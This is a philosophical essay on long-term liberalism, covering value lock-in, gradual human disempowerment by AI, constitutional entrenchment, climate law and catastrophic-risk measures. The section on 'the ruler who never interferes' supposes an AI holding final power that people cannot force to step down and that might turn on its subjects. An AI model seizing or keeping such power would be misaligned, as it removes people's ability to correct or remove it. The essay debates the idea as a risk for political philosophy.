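A regime might also design its citizens never to rebel, and then it wouldn't need to watch them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents might one day choose their children's preferences too.

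This case is difficult for a theory of option-freedom because it isn't obvious that any option has closed. Nobody would stop these citizens from protesting, but they would never want to. On the Ability View, their freedom to protest depends on whether someone who can't bring herself to want something is still able to do it, and philosophers disagree about that. Schmidt also values options mainly because people change and can't predict what they will want. That reason would be weaker here, because citizens designed this way wouldn't change.

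Schmidt's best reply is to consider the designers' position before they fix the population's preferences. They don't know that those preferences are good, and fixing them would end the experiments that might show otherwise. This is a strong reason not to design such a population, but a much weaker reason to free one that already exists.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. This is his own judgment, not the output of a model, and he assumes that we are reasonably likely to get AGI in our lifetimes and that it would drive explosive technological development. He also argues that a regime doesn't need permanent control at the start. It could hold on for 10 years, use them to secure another 20, then use those to secure another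 40, and so on. Ten such rounds add up to 10,230 years. But every round has to succeed, and at a 95% chance per round, the regime has only about a 60% chance of getting through all ten. The argument is much stronger if each round also makes the next more likely to succeed, as MacAskill suggests it might.

### Freer people in a future nobody steers

Lock-in can happen without a dictator. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and states bit by bit, as AI replaces their labour and thinking. Voting and consumer choice would have less effect. States and companies would also need people less, and needing people is part of why they serve human interests now. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment from relative disempowerment, in which people might stay rich and keep the vote but lose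 their collective influence, and the loss could be effectively irreversible.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. All the feedback in them makes things worse, whereas people in real societies also react against what they see coming. People act on their interpretation of a situation, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank, so fear of AI could change events before AI itself does, and the path might then branch or reverse. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. But strikes and mutinies have worked because rulers needed workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to fade, so opposition would have its best chance early on.

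Relative disempowerment is awkward for long-term liberalism because individual freedom could keep rising while it happens. Suppose AI doubles everyone's income and halves their working hours, while elections gradually stop affecting what happens. Each person gains thousands of options and loses one, their already tiny share in changing society's direction. On most ways of adding up individual freedom, this looks like an improvement. Schmidt could answer that collective control protects everyone's other options, so losing it lowers the freedom we should expect people to have later. That's a good answer if the gradual loss of control is likely to end badly, but it has little force if people would stay comfortable permanently. Even then, someone like Gosseries would think they had lost something important.

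Free people can also close off the future on purpose. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who edits their own mind to make their faith unshakeable, and he expects social pressure to push other people into similar edits. He also thinks star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack. If governments auctioned them off, the richest buyers and their heirs might keep them forever. People born later into other families would then be excluded from most of the universe, even though nobody had broken a law.

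Small risks of this kind matter a lot over long periods. If a free society has a 1% chance each century (an invented figure) of making an irreversible choice that ends its freedom, the chance that it is still free after a hundred centuries is about 37%. If the risk is 0.1% per century, it is about 90%. Over that timescale, a society's habits around irreversible choices could matter more than how free its people are today.

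The opposite case is an unfree society that can still change. Spain was a dictatorship until Franco died in 1975, and it held free elections two years later. MacAskill accepts that even a global dictator might decide to give up power or think hard about their values. He doesn't expect this, because people who seize power are more likely to be narcissists or sadists, and nobody would be in a position to argue with them. So individual freedom and a society's ability to change usually go together, but long-term liberals should keep track of both.

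### Can liberals lock in liberalism?

A free society can protect itself from its own irreversible choices by ruling some of them out, for instance with a constitution under which no majority can abolish elections. But this is also a lock-in on the definition MacAskill uses. He points out that the American founders' liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years, and that AGI-enforced institutions might one day make them last far longer. He also sees why people would want this, since leaving your values unprotected can seem reckless if fascists might take over later.

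The same founders also show the danger of lock-in, though. Their constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that rule until then. Americans were free to change the rule after twenty years, but an AGI might have enforced it for twenty thousand years.

Schmidt opposes locking in contested values, but many people contest liberalism. He could reply that freedom is a special case because it lets people pursue other values. That is true of some liberal institutions, such as free speech, elections and the right to leave, but less true of particular rules about property or about who counts as a person. Past liberals made some of their worst mistakes on those two subjects.

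In the master's thesis *Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of future generations*, Ojanen (2019) faces a similar problem with constitutional protections for future people and concludes that later generations must be able to amend them. But the same problem applies to the amendment rule. If a majority can abolish the rule, one bad government can end the arrangement, and if nobody can, the rule is itself locked in.

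A compromise is to make change slow instead of impossible. A country could require two large majorities, twenty years apart, before it altered its most basic liberties. No generation would be stuck forever, and a passing panic would do less harm, but a determined authoritarian movement could wait out the delay. Nobody has found a rule that lets future people correct our mistakes but stops them from making their own, and temporal subsidiarity suggests accepting some risk of new mistakes.

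### The ruler who never interferes

Suppose people hand final power to an AI that leaves them alone. They vote, publish and travel as they like, and the AI would step down if they asked. But nobody could force it to, and it could take away any of their options whenever it chose. This world might do extremely well if we judge it by which options are open.

Republicans would say that these people are dominated, and therefore unfree, because they live as they please only with the AI's permission. Ojanen argues that we already dominate future generations, even where we do them no harm, because nothing stops us from shaping the conditions of their lives arbitrarily. Part of Ojanen's remedy is public deliberation in which people justify their decisions as if future people were present. That might help, but future people still couldn't remove anyone from office. Some power over later people is unavoidable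 because we are born first, but we could avoid creating power like the AI's.

The usual liberal reply, which Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have both developed, is that domination nearly always reduces option-freedom as well. If you depend on a king's goodwill, you may be able to criticise him or keep your job, but probably not both. An option also adds less to your freedom if someone may well take it away before you can use it.

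This seems right about kings. The argument also counts against far more trustworthy rulers if they rule for long enough. If a ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of turning on its subjects, the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 years is about 63%.

The reply fails if the chance is practically zero. MacAskill's procedure for checking an AGI against its original is meant to prevent this kind of drift, and it might succeed. If the AI would refuse to step down, liberals can at least say that people lack one important option. If it would step down when asked and would never interfere, liberals can't point to anything that people are unable to do, so they have to accept that these people are free. Republicans will think this misses the point.

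But nobody could be sure that such an AI would be kind before giving it power, and if they were wrong, they couldn't take the power back. Long-term liberals judge institutions by the results the evidence leads them to expect, so this risk gives them a strong reason not to create such a ruler. A republican would object even to a ruler that was certain to be kind.

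## Does protecting future freedom justify restricting freedom now?

To protect future people, governments often have to restrict people alive today, for example by taxing petrol, keeping cars out of cities or stopping laboratories from working on certain viruses. Several philosophers have concluded that liberals have difficulty defending such measures and have turned to other theories of freedom.

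Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, describes the problem as a dilemma. If governments leave people alone, people keep their freedom from interference but climate change gets worse. An authoritarian government (in his thought experiment, an AI that rules the planet) might solve climate change, but only by destroying freedom. Nudges, such as making meat-free food easier to choose, coerce nobody, but he thinks they bypass people's reasoning. He tries to resolve the dilemma by understanding freedom as what people are actually able to do with their lives, and by tying it to human flourishing and the common good.

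Others prefer the republican idea that freedom is the absence of domination. Fragnière (2017) defends this idea in *Ecological Limits and the Meaning of Freedom*. In the thesis *Ecologie et liberté*, Fragnière argues that liberalism has trouble with ecological limits partly because it equates freedom with freedom of choice. Pinto (2019) observes in *Green Republicanism* that people often reject such limits as unacceptable cuts to freedom. Republicans can answer that a law dominates nobody if citizens control the government that makes it.

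Schmidt replies that this objection leaves out future people's options. Once we count them, a limit on emissions removes some options now to preserve others for future people, and liberals have always accepted such trade-offs. Schmidt and Barrett note that even libertarians let the state stop one person from attacking another.

Schmidt's answer has the advantage of acknowledging that restrictions now take away some freedom. If a carbon tax means you can no longer afford to fly home to see your parents, you have lost an option, even if the tax was adopted democratically. A liberal has to count that loss and show that it is worth bearing. Schmidt is also closer to Coeckelbergh than you might expect from the labels, since the Ability View is about what people can actually do.

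### The German climate decision

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required emissions to fall to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030. It set yearly limits until then but left the following years largely open. People living in Germany, some of them children, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. Parliament had already passed the Act and the court left it in force, although Schmidt describes the court as overturning a proposed bill. In its *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) and the accompanying order, the court found a violation of rights only insofar as the Act lacked adequate rules for updating its targets after 2030. Parliament had until the end of 2022 to add them.

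The German constitution obliges the state to limit global warming, and any temperature limit caps how much more carbon dioxide can be emitted. The more Germany emits before 2030, the faster it has to stop afterwards. Suppose a country has ten years' worth of emissions left at its current rate. If it starts cutting at a steady pace now, it has twenty years to reach zero. If it waits five years, it then has ten, and if it waits eight, it then has four. People with only four years to replace their cars, boilers and factories will face much harsher bans than people with twenty. The people who challenged Germany's Climate Change Act feared an "emergency stop", according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). The judges agreed that one generation may not use up much of the carbon budget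 and leave a drastic burden to the next.

The Federal Constitutional Court's ruling supports Schmidt's central point, but only over decades. The complainants relied on their own rights, as people who expected to be alive after 2030. The court said that unborn people have no such rights, though the state can have a duty to protect future generations. It also found no violation in the size of the emissions cuts required before 2030. The ruling mainly protected freedom from harsh climate laws later, so someone who holds the interference view could accept its reasoning. On the Ability View, floods and droughts would also count as restrictions on freedom.

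In an essay on the decision, Behrendt (2024) argues that the judges were wrong to suppose that fundamental rights themselves can extend through time, and that lawyers have to ask whether we can have legal obligations to future right-holders. Long-term liberals have to answer the moral version of that question, because most of the people they care about won't be born for centuries.

### The Swamping Objection

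If future people's freedom can justify restrictions now, it might justify far too many. The Scale Argument relies on billions or trillions of future lives, and almost any interference with people alive today looks small next to those numbers. Schmidt calls this worry the Swamping Objection. He says it would be odd for liberals to end up endorsing interference for the sake of "a long and glorious future".

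Schmidt replies that some restrictions seem right, as in the climate case, so a theory that allowed none would be worse. He adds that the danger is smaller on weak or medium longtermism. But he accepts that even these versions might seem to give the far future an odd amount of weight for a liberal theory, so he relies mainly on the reply that long-term and near-term freedom usually go together.

The broad version of this reply, General Convergence, holds that if we care about good long-term distributions of freedom, we typically have strong but defeasible reasons to preserve and promote freedom in the near term. The best policy for the long run will usually be a fairly good one for today, though not necessarily the best.

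Schmidt mainly argues that freedom now makes later freedom more likely. Institutions tend to last, often because they work or somebody benefits from them, and sometimes because a constitution makes them hard to change. He observes that promises of a brief dictatorship followed by a free communist society have not turned out well. Freedom can also reinforce itself, because people who can argue and experiment get better at solving problems. Unfreedom can reinforce itself too, as when a rich elite captures the courts and parliament and uses them to become richer. In the extreme case, a dictatorship might use AI to lock in its rule, and strong liberal institutions make that less likely.

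Persistence matters less the further ahead we look. Suppose, using invented figures, that in each generation a free society has a 10% chance of becoming unfree, and an unfree one has a 10% chance of becoming free. After one generation, the chance of being free is 90% for a society that started free and 10% for one that started unfree. After ten generations the chances are about 55% and 45%, and after thirty they are almost the same. So ordinary persistence is a good reason to protect freedom now for people in 2323, but a weak one for people in 3000. For the later group, the possibility of lock-in matters much more, because lock-in would stop societies from switching back.

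### Do measures against catastrophe make the living freer?

General Convergence is most plausible for ordinary politics. When human survival is at stake, governments might keep finding reasons to override people's freedom. Schmidt therefore adds Risk Convergence, the claim that most measures against catastrophic risk protect long-term freedom and are also likely to preserve or increase the freedom that living people can expect.

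His first argument is that catastrophes destroy freedom, could happen soon and can be made less likely cheaply. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, confined people to their homes, made many of them poorer and cut lives short. On likelihood, Schmidt cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the total existential risk for this century at roughly 1 in 6. That figure covers extinction, permanent collapse and similar disasters. Spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 1.8% per decade. Ord's estimate is one researcher's judgement, but even a tenth of it would be a serious risk to people alive now.

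Schmidt wrote in 2022 and 2023, as a pandemic was ending and Russia's president was threatening nuclear war. AI risk, often dismissed as science fiction, had recently become a mainstream topic, and Schmidt noted that nearly every week brought AI achievements that would have seemed impossible a few years earlier. His argument doesn't depend on any one of these dangers, since even someone who thinks dangerous AI is a century away has reason to worry about a war or a pandemic next year.

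On cost, Schmidt relies on Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that reducing catastrophic risk passes the cost-benefit tests used in US policy even if we count only near-term benefits. This is a good reason for governments to do more, but only up to a point. Suppose the first $10 billion of pandemic defences prevents $50 billion of expected harm to living people, the next $10 billion prevents $20 billion, and a third $10 billion prevents $5 billion. A government that cares only about living people will stop after the second. A longtermist may want the third and several more. The same happens when the measures restrict people's freedom instead of using public money, so near-term and long-term liberals can agree on the first measures and disagree about later ones.

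Schmidt's second argument uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which nobody can have children any more. Scheffler argues that much of what we do, such as research, writing novels or building good institutions, would then lose a great deal of its value and meaning. If so, making extinction less likely makes our present options more valuable, and better options add more to our overall freedom.

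This argument is stronger when extinction is certain than when the risk is small. Suppose half the value of your options depends on later generations existing, and that this half shrinks in proportion to the risk of extinction. Removing a 1% risk would then make your options only about half a per cent more valuable. Schmidt says the argument fails once extinction is so unlikely that reducing the risk further wouldn't improve our options.

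The third argument comes from Maria Paola Ferretti's 2016 work on the ethics of risk. On her view, your freedom depends partly on how likely you are to be able to use your options. In Schmidt's example, your partner resolves to play Russian roulette with you in your sleep at some point this year. You are already less free, even if the chamber turns out to be empty, because you are less likely to be able to carry out your plans. Likewise, a government that reduces the risk of a global catastrophe makes everyone freer, other things being equal.

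### When the protection costs freedom too

A measure that protects future freedom may itself close options. To use illustrative figures, suppose everyone has 100 units of freedom, and a measure would remove a one-off risk of losing all of it but close 5% of people's options.

| Risk of losing everything | Expected freedom without the measure | Expected freedom with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 95 |
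| 10% | 90 | 95 |

The measure makes living people freer in expectation if the risk is 10%, but less free if it is 1%. At the lower risk, near-term and long-term freedom can conflict. If the restriction ends with the present generation, each later generation of the same size gains one unit per person, because it is now certain to exist. The living lose four units each, so if we simply add up the units, five later generations are enough to outweigh that loss, which is a small-scale example of the Swamping Objection.

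But if the restriction stays in place forever, every later generation also has 95 units instead of an expected 99, and each additional generation adds to the expected loss. So the large number of future people doesn't automatically favour restrictions. Since institutions tend to persist, a government that wants to restrict freedom for the sake of the future should have to show how the restriction will end.

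### Would Bostrom's surveillance state pass?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a case in which the restriction might never end. According to Schmidt and Barrett, he worries that we may have been lucky so far that the known ways to cause a global disaster are expensive and difficult. If people could one day build nuclear weapons or pandemic viruses at home, preventing disaster might take a global surveillance state that violated freedom and privacy on a massive scale.

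Here the danger would return in every generation, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the weapon. Suppose each generation faces a 1% risk of losing everything, and permanent surveillance would remove that risk but also take away 5% of everyone's options. The present generation's expected freedom would still drop from 99 units to 95. But by the sixth generation, expected freedom would be 95 units with surveillance and about 94 without it, and by the hundredth, 95 and 37. Risk Convergence therefore fails for the present generation, while the case for surveillance gets stronger with each later one.

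Long-term liberals can reply that a surveillance state is itself a long-term danger. Schmidt and Barrett argue that free societies are less likely to lock in bad values, and that a strong commitment to freedom may reduce the risk of totalitarian rule. They also think longtermists should be alarmed by a government that declares a permanent emergency. Suppose surveillance lowers the chance of extinction by three percentage points, and a permanent tyranny would leave people with 20 units of freedom out of 100. In terms of expected freedom, surveillance then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of such a tyranny by more than 3.75 points, even before we count its everyday harms. Nobody can estimate these risks precisely enough to tell whether surveillance would do more harm than good.

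This is a strong case against building such a state on speculation, and for first trying narrower measures, such as controls on the few companies that sell dangerous materials. The case is weaker if, as Bostrom supposes, almost anyone could kill millions and no milder measure would stop them. Long-term liberals would then probably have to accept a lot of surveillance, and liberals who cared only about people alive now might have to as well, if the near-term risk were high enough.

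### Constraints

Even where convergence holds, it doesn't protect each person. Suppose a government jails 500 innocent virologists for life because one of them might someday build a weapon, and this lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Total near-term freedom increases, so the policy is consistent with Risk Convergence even though jailing the virologists is an outrage.

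Liberals need something besides convergence to rule out restricting freedom now for the sake of future freedom. Schmidt says that longtermists can add constraints, which forbid some acts even when they would do more good, and prerogatives, which let people give their own concerns extra weight. Prerogatives help less here. We accept that parents favour their own children but, as Schmidt and Barrett note, we expect legislators to set such ties aside.

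Schmidt's duty to avoid severe violations of people's freedom, which covers the virologists, is already the start of a constraint. But in the Scale Argument he lets violations add up. If they simply add up, jailing 500 innocent people now is justified whenever it prevents the unjust jailing of 5,000 later. A real constraint forbids jailing the 500 even then. The duty can answer the Swamping Objection only if Schmidt understands it in this stricter way.

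Most people who accept moral constraints think they can be overridden when enough is at stake, and Schmidt and Barrett discuss an argument that builds on this view. Its premises are that the good an institution does largely outweighs other considerations when the stakes are very high, and that the stakes are very high whenever an institution significantly affects the long-term future. It follows that we should choose such institutions largely by the good they do. Suppose a government may jail an innocent person if this saves a million lives. With 10¹⁴ expected future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million saves a million lives in expectation, so the constraint against jailing innocent people could be overridden so easily that it would protect almost nobody.

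A better constraint would not depend on the expected total of freedom. It might allow a restriction only when a disaster is likely and close, the restriction would probably prevent it, nothing milder would, and the restriction is temporary. That would permit a quarantine during a deadly outbreak but not jailing the virologists. Long-term liberals who accepted this constraint would sometimes reject the policy with the most expected freedom. Schmidt can accept that because he assumes only weak longtermism, but a strong longtermist would find it much harder.

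Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also said that climate protection takes no absolute precedence over other constitutional interests, but that it gains weight as climate change gets worse. People will keep their rights against unreasonable burdens after 2030, but a burden that would be unreasonable today may be reasonable by then. Anyone who wants to keep future restrictions mild therefore has a reason to accept some now.
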